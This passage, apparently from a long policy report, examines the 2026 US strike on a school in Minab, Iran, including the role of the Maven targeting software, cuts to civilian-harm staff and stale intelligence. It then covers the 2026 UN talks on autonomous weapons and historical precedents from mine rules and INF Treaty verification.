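Commanders could also have ordered target vetting, a separate check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. American doctrine makes this check optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the review included formal vetting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting was a neglected career and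 that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for it.

Cohen reports that analysts finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week of the strike, but by early July nobody had ordered the third, in which the DIA normally reviews all the relevant intelligence. His sources thought leaders wanted to avoid embarrassment. An American official said instead that a separate investigation by a general from outside Central Command had replaced the third stage. That general reportedly submitted a report in April, and Central Command kept it, saying that the failures went back years and needed further study.

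### Over-reliance on AI, and 1,000 targets in a day

In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission reported that the United States was responsible for the strike on the school and for another on a sports facility, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). Shalev quotes the mission's conclusion that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had "committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack". "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court needs to convict. The mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

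Bloomberg's investigation appeared a few days later and drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. Erfan's summary lists three compounding failures: outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI under time pressure. His headline that the Pentagon blames AI overstates what he reports, because AI is only one of the three failures and the Pentagon has not published its findings.

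Staff relied on Maven to build and vet proposed target lists, which cut the work from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command also expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the Minab site, and it did not. They took the lack of a warning to mean that the software had checked the intelligence, whereas people in the experiments on automation bias followed a wrong answer from the machine.

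Bloomberg's account and CNN's could both be true, although only in CNN's did the software give warnings. The platform may have attached a general warning to old records, while Maven did not compare a record with other evidence about the same place. If the warning appeared on hundreds of records, officers could easily have come to ignore it. But if the alerts were specific to Minab and visible in Maven, the people who dismissed them would bear much more of the responsibility. It is not clear from the public accounts which kind of warning the software gave.

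American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one about every 86 seconds. Planners had prepared many of these targets over years, so the rate does not show how long officers considered each one. But hundreds of locations were added to the target list in the weeks before the war, and three people familiar with vetting told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been checked again. By 8 April, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

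Speed can increase the number of wrong strikes even if the software never adds a mistake of its own:

wrong strikes = targets × share of records that hide a civilian site × share of those that reviewers miss

Suppose one record in 1,000 hides a school or clinic, and careful reviewers catch nine out of ten of these. In a campaign of 1,300 targets, they would miss 0.13 such sites on average. Now suppose software lets the same staff prepare 13,000 targets, and in their hurry they catch only half. They would miss 6.5 on average, 50 times as many. The larger number of targets increases the misses tenfold, and the weaker review increases them another fivefold.

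Commanders accept this risk because they expect speed to bring a military advantage. People familiar with Maven told The Washington Post that the fast pace reduced Iran's ability to strike back. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former US official Steven Feldstein argues that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory, and that targeting systems do not address whether more strikes will win a war. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

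### Cuts to the staff who protect civilians

In 2022 the Pentagon launched a programme to reduce civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were and studying the risks more closely before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon cut the staff for this work by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team shrank from ten to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

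A former Pentagon employee told TribLive that the cuts also stopped work on updating the no-strike lists, which record protected places such as schools and hospitals. The lists were already known to be out of date. Central Command's spokesman denied that only one person was left on the mission but gave no other number.

Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year. That is plausible for the campaign as a whole, but less certain for Minab. The programme existed for about three years while the school was wrongly labelled, and nobody corrected the record. But a specialist mapping civilians around the naval base just before the attack would have had a good chance of noticing a school with its own website. Ten people could not have studied 1,000 sites closely in a few days, but they could have started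 with those near homes and schools.

### What Palantir and Anthropic knew

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. The claim about data is fair, since the DIA maintained the record, but some users had expected Maven to catch stale intelligence. Palantir and these users may both be honest, since the company could have delivered what its contract required while officers believed that the software did more. A technical test of Maven would not reveal such a misunderstanding, so investigators would have to ask the officers what they thought the software checked.

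Anthropic seems to have known even less. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that he said a human makes the final decision. When Anthropic sued the government in March, its lawyers cited media reports for the claim that the military had used the company's tools in the attack on Iran. The lawyers may have had legal reasons to rely on public sources, but the citations are consistent with Amodei not knowing Claude's role.

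This limits what a company's conditions of use can achieve. Anthropic forbids the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. An officer who asks Claude to summarise intelligence about a naval base, and then approves a strike, would break neither rule. If the company cannot see what happens on classified networks, it also cannot tell whether customers are obeying its rules. Klare reports that the Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from providing services and recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to replace it. Replacing the model does not correct the database or let the new supplier see more of how the military uses its product.

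### More checking by AI

After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target, search for reasons to disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Erfan treats this as fixing exactly the gap that investigators had described. The new functions show that such a check was technically possible, but not that Palantir was obliged to provide it earlier. The Decoder adds that the Pentagon has announced an initiative on AI agents, and that some targeting experts want software to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps.

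Comparing targets with public maps could be an improvement because it uses information missing from the military's own records. A program that only rereads the official database would have repeated the error at Minab. Even a good check needs people with time to respond to it. Suppose one target in 1,000 is actually a school, and the software always flags it but also flags 5 percent of the valid targets. Officers would then receive about 50 false alarms for each real one. Commanders who had bypassed warnings to save time might do so again unless the system blocks a strike until someone has resolved the flag.

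There is also little public evidence on whether such systems reduce harm overall. Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, where a single accident can turn people against a technology that is safer on average. But good statistics exist on car accidents per mile, and armed forces publish nothing similar. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the early use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which increased after Maven's introduction. Maven did not necessarily cause the increase, because the US government also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

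### What people could have known in March

By 18 March, the evidence supported the conclusion that an American missile had hit the school because of an old record that several people should have checked. Later reports have added to this account but not overturned it. The evidence did not support the confident claims, also made by then, that AI had probably caused the strike or that it had not. Nobody outside the military had examined the system's role, so those who blamed AI in early March were guessing. People who ruled AI out had shown only that the label came from people, and Bloomberg did not report until six months later that officers had relied on Maven to do part of the checking.

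People with no access to Maven could have seen some of the danger before the war. The audit office had described the database's weaknesses in 2020, and the government had ended the civilian-harm programme in 2025. Anyone who also knew that commanders planned to strike 1,000 targets in a day could have predicted that some records would be wrong and that staff would miss some of the errors. They could not have predicted that this particular school would be hit, but they would have had good reason to demand that someone recheck every old record before the first strike. That would have been good advice whether or not the planners used AI.

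Assigning responsibility requires more detail. Maven's logs could show whether the site came from an old list or a new query, what warnings appeared on screen, and how long the approving officer looked at them. Records of Claude's use could show whether anyone had asked it about Minab. The Pentagon presumably holds this evidence, and officials told Bloomberg in September that its report had been nearly complete for months. By 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

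## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

The main international talks on military AI take place in Geneva and deal with autonomous weapons, which don't need a person to approve each target. The software used in the strike on Minab would probably fall outside these talks, because American officers approved the strike. Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 but agreed on a description of them only in September 2026. In November, they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

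The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which dates from 1980 and has 128 member states, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. The convention is a framework, and its restrictions are in five protocols on particular kinds of weapon, such as mines and incendiary weapons. One protocol, adopted in 1995, bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. It set a precedent within the convention for banning a weapon before any army regularly used it in war.

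Members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. The advantage is that any rule they adopt has the consent of the major military powers.

Experts met informally three times from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The member states then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, in which diplomats from any member state can take part, with military and legal advisers. From 2024 to 2026 the group met for 30 days under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. Its mandate, reprinted in the report of an annual members' meeting (United Nations, 2025), was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last four words allowed states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one to work on the same text.

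### Why states have disputed the definition

The definition of an autonomous weapon determines which weapons a later rule would restrict, including some that armies already own. In a 2018 working paper, China listed five characteristics. The weapon would have to be lethal, act without human control for its whole mission, be impossible to stop, strike indiscriminately, and learn from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so states would give up very little by banning it. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons has a much broader definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

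A Patriot battery in automatic mode fires unless its crew stops it. It would therefore meet the American definition but not the Chinese one, which covers only weapons that people cannot stop. The United States can accept a broad definition because its directive requires reviews of these weapons but does not ban them. How broad a definition a state will accept therefore depends partly on the rules it expects to follow.

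States have also disagreed about individual words, such as "lethal", which they argued over at a session in September 2025 (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). According to a United Nations transcript, Israel welcomed a reference to lethal force in a later debate. The word could matter for a weapon that attacks radars or vehicles and kills people only because they happen to be inside.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons combined with other technology. Together they must be able to find, choose and attack a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A weapon can therefore qualify without using machine learning, whereas the test that Simmons-Edler and colleagues proposed excludes hand-written software.

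In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari calls the wording a mixed success. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded equipment that merely helps, such as a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The new phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a program elsewhere may check it, and whichever launcher is closest may fire. Sari argues that it may be impossible to tell in advance which combination of these parts will count as the weapon. If every part that might contribute counts, states might have to conduct legal reviews of equipment that is not a weapon. In den Bosch, however, told delegates that the old and new phrases mean essentially the same thing.

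Sari's objection is reasonable, but it matters more for some rules than for others. A state that has to review too many sensors loses time and money. If the same wording determined what states had to destroy, they could argue for years about what belonged to each network.

### Rules about capability and rules about control

Drafters can restrict a weapon based on its technical capabilities, or they can require a certain amount of human judgement and control whenever someone uses it. The table illustrates the difference with two versions of a drone that has a terminal guidance module, like the one from TAF Drones. One version can only follow a target that the pilot has marked, while the other can also search for targets by itself.

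| Drone and attack | Rule based on capability | Rule based on human control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow-only drone; the pilot marks one truck before the link fails | Probably not an autonomous weapon, because a person identified and selected the target | Enough control, if the pilot had checked the truck |
| Searching drone; the pilot marks one truck and leaves the search function off | Autonomous weapon on a literal reading, because it is capable of searching | Enough control, for the same reason |
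| Searching drone; the crew sends it to a wood to attack any truck it recognises | Autonomous weapon | Enough control only if the crew has good grounds to know which trucks are there |

A rule based on a weapon's capabilities treats the first two attacks differently, even though the same thing happens in both. It treats the last two alike because they use the same drone, although in one of them nobody has seen the target.

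The crew in the last case has at least chosen the type of target. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* made clear that a weapon could still count as autonomous when a person had set its target parameters. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* supports this view with the laws of war, which require attackers to verify the particular object they are about to attack. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that the thing a sensor has found is a launcher "rather than an ice-cream van". On this reading, an order to attack trucks does not verify any particular truck. This reading leaves open how well a machine would have to recognise trucks before its own check was good enough.

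The September report uses both approaches. Its text defines the weapons it covers by their capability, and requires armed forces to exercise control and human judgement when using them. In the middle case in the table, the drone would count as an autonomous weapon, but an attack on a truck that the pilot had checked would comply, so the broad definition causes little trouble. It would cause more if states banned all the weapons it covers.

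Governments don't agree on what control means. Italy's delegate said people could exercise it directly or indirectly. Türkiye's delegate said the references to control neither set a legal standard beyond existing law nor required constant direct control of a weapon. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control. Two armies could therefore follow very different practices and both say they comply.

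*Target profiles* (2020), by Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, suggests a way to avoid some of these arguments. It would define the subject by a process, whatever the equipment looks like. In this process, a system matches sensor data to a "target profile", a pattern that triggers the use of force. For a mine, the profile might be a certain weight on the ground. For the searching drone, it would be whatever its recogniser treats as a truck. Drafters could then limit which profiles armies may use, for instance by forbidding profiles of people, without having to decide how autonomous a weapon is. But a reviewer would still have to find out what a trained recogniser actually responds to, which is hard for a neural network.

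### Who wanted more detail first

In the week after the group adopted its report, members met to prepare for November's Review Conference, which is held about every five years. An automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, contains statements from both sides of the dispute over timing.

The United States praised the new description of autonomous weapons but said the group needed more time on other questions, including how existing law applies to the weapons and when a state must review a system again after modifying it. The United States asked for a multi-year mandate, more sessions and subgroups on legal and technical issues. India wanted "sufficient time" for further deliberation because the technology was changing quickly, and it warned against stigmatising the technology. Japan also wanted states to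 develop their common understanding further.

France gave a more detailed list of what was missing, which included reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, the technical characteristics of tests, and the practical side of accountability. Despite these gaps, France said it could accept a negotiating mandate, or another mandate if that was what everyone could agree on.

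Austria replied most directly to the states that wanted more discussion. Its delegate said that rapid technical change left "no more time to dwell" and that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate after more than a decade of deliberations. Switzerland thought continuing as before would not match the urgency of the problem. Panama doubted that a group repeating ten years of discussion was worth its cost. It proposed that, if members renewed the old mandate anyway, the group should meet for no more than five days.

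Some of the missing details are facts that experts could help to establish, such as which tests reveal how a weapon behaves in unfamiliar terrain. Others are choices that research cannot settle. For example, governments would have to decide, normally by negotiating, how large a software update must be before a state has to repeat its legal review. The case for more expert work is therefore good for testing but weak for several other items on the American and French lists.

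There is also evidence that the September text has gaps for political reasons. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists a revised draft dated 3 September, one day before adoption, which fits the complaint. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also found that the report left out some of the group's progress, but considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiations.

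The American position was more than a request for delay, because additional sessions and subgroups would mean more work. The United States also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law to these weapons, as a confidence-building measure. Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for any additional restrictions and said that autonomous weapons could bring large humanitarian advantages. This position did not depend on missing details, so a better test method would probably not change it.

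Support for negotiating grew anyway. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 members of the convention among them. That was slightly more than half the membership, but a single objection can block negotiations.

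### A ban on weapons that nobody understands well enough

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. Its reasoning starts from existing law, which requires a commander to judge before an attack whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander who cannot foresee what the weapon will hit cannot make that judgement, so using the weapon would be wrong even if it hit only soldiers.

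The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It proposes limits on what other autonomous weapons may target, and on where and for how long armies may use them. In its working paper for the group's last session, the ICRC (2026) defended the prohibitions in the July draft and called that draft's description of autonomous weapons workable. In an accompanying summary, it recommended allowing such weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", like tanks and warships. This would rule out attacks on a bridge or house that becomes a target because of how the enemy uses it.

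Part of the idea remained in September. In den Bosch told members that the report's risk-reduction measures are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. He described this requirement as part of risk reduction, whereas the ICRC wants failure to understand a weapon to be a ground for prohibiting it.

An obvious objection is that nobody can apply the standard without tests, because "sufficiently" has no number attached to it. Suppose thousands of trials have shown that a drone's recogniser mistakes one civilian truck in 1,000 for a military one. The drone would make 0.005 mistakes on average in a stretch of desert with five civilian trucks, while a swarm of such drones scanning a city with 5,000 would make about five. The users can predict the result equally well in both places, at least if city trucks resemble those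 in the trials. To decide whether that result is acceptable, they still need the details that proponents of the specificity argument want, namely the error rate, the number of trucks and some idea of how the weapon behaves in new surroundings.

The word "explained" raises a separate problem, because it doesn't specify how detailed the explanation must be. Hardly any weapon with a trained recogniser would pass if the explanation had to show why a neural network classified a particular object as a tank, but nearly all would pass if it were enough to say that the network was trained on pictures of tanks. Stop Killer Robots likewise links understanding a weapon's effects to its predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

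Supporters of the ban can reply that it shifts the burden of proof to governments. Critics may have to show that a weapon is dangerous under an ordinary ban, which they cannot do while its workings are secret. The ICRC's standard instead requires a government to show that it understands a weapon before using it. A government that has run no realistic tests may not use the weapon, and outsiders can conclude this without knowing the weapon's error rate. The lack of tests is therefore no reason to postpone the rule.

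Some cases would also be clear without a detailed test. A weapon that kept changing its own targeting criteria during a mission could behave differently from the version its developers had examined. A commander who sent a drone to search an area for targets without knowing whether civilians were there could not foresee its effects, however accurately it recognised targets.

This reply is convincing on the principle but less so in practice, because each government would judge its own tests and probably keep them secret. Parnas's argument about missile defence also applies, since passing many tests can give false confidence when the enemy controls the conditions. France was right to want an agreed minimum for tests, which would make the rule harder to abuse, but states could adopt the principle first and work out the minimum afterwards. Other governments would still need some way to check compliance.

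### What happened to two rules about mines

Like autonomous weapons, mines attack without a person choosing the particular victim, and states have twice tried to control them through rules about their technical features. Floating mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 went on sinking ships after the war had ended. In response, a 1907 conference at The Hague produced a convention on contact mines at sea. It prohibits unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose.

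The rule is simple enough that a navy can comply with it without a theory of autonomy, and an engineer can test the mechanism with a clock. But the convention set no deadline for states without suitable mines, which only had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible". It also applied only if every country fighting in a war had joined, and Russia had not, so it did not formally bind the sides in the First World War. During that war, thousands of mines washed up on the coast of the neutral Netherlands, and some of them could still explode.

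The convention's wording also became outdated as technology changed. It covers mines that explode on contact, so it did not clearly apply to the magnetic mines that Germany began laying in large numbers in 1939, which react to a ship's steel hull without touching it. States did not always comply with the one-hour limit, but the San Remo Manual of 1994, an expert restatement of the law of naval warfare, kept it for free-floating mines in general. Mines still come loose, however. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, drifting mines reached the Bosphorus, where Turkish divers had to deal with them.

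The second rule comes from the CCW itself. In 1996 its members revised the protocol on land mines and set reliability standards for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At most 10 percent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that makes it inoperable, for example when its battery runs out. Together, the two mechanisms must leave no more than one mine in 1,000 working after 120 days.

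If the two mechanisms fail independently, the figures imply a standard for the back-up:

0.10 × chance that the back-up fails ≤ 0.001, so the back-up may fail at most 1 percent of the time

An army that scattered 10,000 mines could thus leave up to 1,000 unexploded after a month and up to 10 still working after four months. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need to lay about 3,000 mines and find none working after 120 days to be reasonably sure of meeting the standard. That test is expensive but feasible. Nobody could test a target recogniser as conclusively, because its performance, unlike a timer's, depends on what an enemy does.

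Field results can still differ from tests and design figures. Congress's audit office reported in 2002 that clearance crews in Kuwait had found more American scatterable mines left over from the 1991 war than the Pentagon's claimed reliability implied. Those mines predate the 1996 standard.

It is hard to say how well states have kept to the 1996 rates, because members report on their own measures each year and no outside inspectors test the mines. China and Pakistan used an option to postpone compliance for up to nine years for mines they already had. In the war in Ukraine, forces have scattered Soviet-designed PFM-1 mines, one version of which has no self-destruction mechanism, although both Russia and Ukraine belong to the protocol. By contrast, the United States went further than the protocol in 2004, when it pledged to stop using any land mine without a self-destruction mechanism after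 2010.

Many governments thought the 1996 rules too weak and too complicated. In 1997 they agreed outside the CCW to ban anti-personnel mines altogether, and more than 160 states eventually joined. The ban is easier to apply than the 1996 rules because nobody has to measure a failure rate. Five European countries near Russia have recently left it.

For autonomous weapons, a time limit looks more promising than a limit on the error rate. A rule that a searching drone must shut down after 30 minutes would limit the area in which it could make mistakes, and drafters could write the rule without knowing the drone's error rate. The example of magnetic mines suggests that drafters should avoid tying the rule to one kind of sensor or software.

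### The decision of November 2026

The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November under a Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news service Jurist. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort for a binding protocol. A proposal to negotiate one by 2028 had majority support early in the week, and about a dozen states wanted to finish negotiations within a year.

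*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal became weaker. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for such rules, and some of the account comes from talk in the corridors, but it is the most detailed one available. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening the main verbs and nouns were all in brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon the text called for a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.

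At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still contained a promise to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to negotiating and to the mention of prohibitions. By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. Members will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons. Løvold blames both countries, but Løvold's account of the last night describes only Russia's objections in detail. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also names the United States among the opponents of a treaty mandate.

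European governments wanted more, though to different degrees. Austria, Belgium and Ireland helped lead the campaign for a binding protocol. Switzerland had said in September that it wanted a binding instrument but could accept one with some non-binding parts. The United Kingdom had asked only for a new mandate that could "command broad support". Peru's ambassador, who chaired the committee on the subject, had called the September report a solid foundation for further work.

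The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward, but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The Swiss view has some basis, since the group's task has grown from listing elements to drafting a whole instrument. However, the same consensus rule will apply in 2028. A state that would not accept the word "negotiate" has little reason to accept a binding protocol two years later unless its interests change, so a voluntary text seems more likely.

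### The General Assembly and a treaty outside the convention

Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. The UN General Assembly is one possibility, because it decides by majority. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on resolutions about autonomous weapons each year since 2023. The first passed by 164 votes to 5 and the one in November 2025 by 156 to 5, each with 8 abstentions. The United States voted for the first and against the 2025 resolution, while Russia opposed both. These resolutions are not binding, but the Assembly can also convene treaty negotiations.

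South Africa, South Korea and India warned in September against moving the subject to other forums. They have a point about participation, since no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons that came out of talks the Assembly convened in 2017. The United States, Russia and China also stayed out of the mine ban, but its members destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, because many ordinary armies had held them. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the major powers would change little if those powers remained the main users, but it could achieve considerably more if cheap drones that choose their own targets spread to most of the world's armies.

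## How US and Soviet inspectors told permitted missiles from banned ones

If states agree to limit autonomous weapons, someone will have to tell permitted systems from banned ones that look much the same. The United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987. The treaty banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres. The treaty still allowed the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one warhead and a range of 10,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union planned to keep building SS-25s and to station them at some former SS-20 bases. American negotiators worried that an SS-25's sealed canister might hide an SS-20.

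### What the two missiles had in common

Sources disagree on how closely the SS-20 and SS-25 resembled each other. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes them as "externally identical", whereas The Moscow Times (2012) says the SS-25 was slightly larger. The most detailed account is the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from an official American history. It reports that the missiles had similar first stages, came in canisters of similar size and weight, and left the factory in similar railcars. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages were 2.87 and 3.07 metres long respectively. DeVolpi (1989), in *Arms Control Treaty Verification*, adds that their diameters differed enough to show up on a radiograph. The missiles were therefore hard to tell apart only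 while they were packed.

Article VI of the treaty, reprinted in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987), let each country build a permitted missile with one stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned missile, as long as no other stage was similar. Negotiators could write this rule only because they knew how the missiles' stages were built.

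### At the factory gate

Both missiles came from a plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals. Up to 30 American inspectors could watch its gates day and night and patrol its perimeter, but they could not go inside. They weighed and measured departing vehicles and could X-ray any canister large enough for an SS-20. Eight times a year, they could have a canister opened and measure the missile in it. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a plant in Utah that had made motors for the American Pershing II.

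Eight openings a year may sound too few to matter. But suppose that one canister in ten held an SS-20 and that the X-rays missed them all. The chance of finding at least one in a year would be

1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 57%

The chance of detection would rise to 92 percent over three years. The openings would probably have missed a single hidden missile, but one missile would have added little to the Soviet arsenal.

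### Counting warheads from outside

At the bases, inspectors used neutrons to tell one warhead from three. *Detecting Nuclear Warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990), a study by American and Soviet scientists, explains why this is possible. Weapon-grade plutonium contains about 6 percent plutonium-240, whose nuclei often split spontaneously and release neutrons. In the study's model of a warhead with four kilograms of plutonium, about 400,000 neutrons leave the surface every second. Five metres away, about 1,270 neutrons cross each square metre per second, some 25 times the natural background. A uranium warhead can emit as few as 30 neutrons a second, too few to detect at that distance, so the method depended on the warheads containing plutonium.

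The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured the radiation from missiles at two Soviet bases, one with SS-20s and one with SS-25s. The Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmarks. On later visits, inspectors took a reading outside each canister and compared it with the benchmark. If the two differed by no more than 50 percent, both sides accepted that the missile was permitted. Otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister. Inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the readings.

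A tolerance of 50 percent was enough to tell permitted missiles from banned ones. If an SS-25 gives a reading of 100, any reading from 50 to 150 passes, while three similar warheads would give about 300. The real warheads differed in design, so the true ratio may not have been three, and it made sense to measure real missiles instead of relying on a calculation.

The neutron reading alone could not have stopped a determined cheat. *Absence Measurements* (Glaser, 2022) reports that 15 to 20 centimetres of plastic containing boron blocks about 90 percent of the neutrons from a plutonium source. If each centimetre blocks the same share of the neutrons reaching it, about five centimetres would halve the reading from 300 to 150. A cheat could also have put a single warhead on an SS-20, because the detector responded to the warheads, not the missile. Opening a randomly chosen canister was a check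 against both methods.

### What the inspectors were not supposed to learn

Negotiators chose the neutron detector partly because it revealed so little. A warhead emits gamma rays at energies that depend on its materials, and a good detector can measure those energies precisely. Neutron detectors generally count neutrons of all energies together, so they can show that one canister holds more plutonium than another without showing how the plutonium is arranged.

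DeVolpi lists "lack of unnecessary resolution" among the requirements for such instruments. He thought neither country would accept an image showing the size of a warhead's main components or the distances between them. Both sides recorded and processed the neutron data, so the Soviet escorts knew exactly what the Americans had learned. According to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories, these measurements were the treaty's only check on the nuclear components.

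The two countries eliminated 2,692 missiles, including the last declared SS-20 in May 1991. Sandia Lab News reports that inspectors under the later START and New START treaties used the same equipment to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were.

### Bombers that had to look different

Aircraft posed a similar problem in SALT II, a treaty on strategic weapons that the two countries signed in 1979 but never brought into force. Some bombers shared an airframe with tankers or patrol aircraft, and only the bombers counted towards the limits. The negotiators therefore required "functionally related observable differences". To avoid being counted as a bomber, an aircraft had to have a visible difference showing that it could not do a bomber's job. The lack of a bomb bay would qualify, but new paint would not, because paint does not affect what an aircraft can carry.

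To apply this rule, negotiators had to know which parts a bomber needs, which of them a satellite can see, and how quickly a mechanic could put them back. This knowledge helped them interpret evidence and also create it, because they could ask a country to build the difference into an aircraft.

A visible difference is weaker evidence if it has no function. The US Air Force added curved fairings to the wings of the B-52Gs it equipped with cruise missiles, so that Soviet satellites could identify these bombers. But the missiles did not need the fairings, so a country that wanted to cheat could have left them off. START, signed in 1991, added exhibitions at which each country showed the other how its versions of a bomber differed.

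### When access costs more than it saves

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use the tension between checking and secrecy to explain why arms control is uncommon. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), they start from a puzzle. Two rivals that both build more weapons may end up no safer than before, so both would save money by agreeing to stop. Each needs access to the other's forces to be sure that it is complying, but this access can also reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. A country will therefore accept a deal only if

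savings from having fewer weapons > security lost through the access needed to detect cheating

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors searching Iraq for banned weapons needed to enter sites belonging to Saddam Hussein's security services, and the United States could use what the inspectors saw to choose targets. Iraq may therefore have had a reason to obstruct them even at sites where it had nothing illegal to hide.

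However, the amount of access inspectors need depends on how they check. The United States could not have been confident about what was in the SS-25 canisters from satellites alone, and a full scan of the warheads would have revealed secrets that the Soviet Union would never have agreed to share. The neutron detector gave inspectors a useful check that revealed less than a full scan.

### A scheme for 24 technologies

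Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make this trade-off worst. Their answer uses distinguishability and integration, the two properties introduced at the start. They judge distinguishability from four things:

- whether military and civilian versions look different
- whether engineers develop them in different ways
- whether armed forces deploy them in recognisable patterns
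- how quickly someone could convert a civilian version to military use

They judge integration by how many uses a technology has and how cheaply people can adopt it.

Their dataset covers 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. They used government archives and histories of negotiations to rate each one high or low on both properties. They then examined whether states had tried to limit it and what hindered those attempts. A technology that changed over time could count as more than one case, which gave 29 cases in all.

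| Type of technology | Cases | Examples | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | Agreements with few technical obstacles |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, checked by national intelligence or limited inspections |
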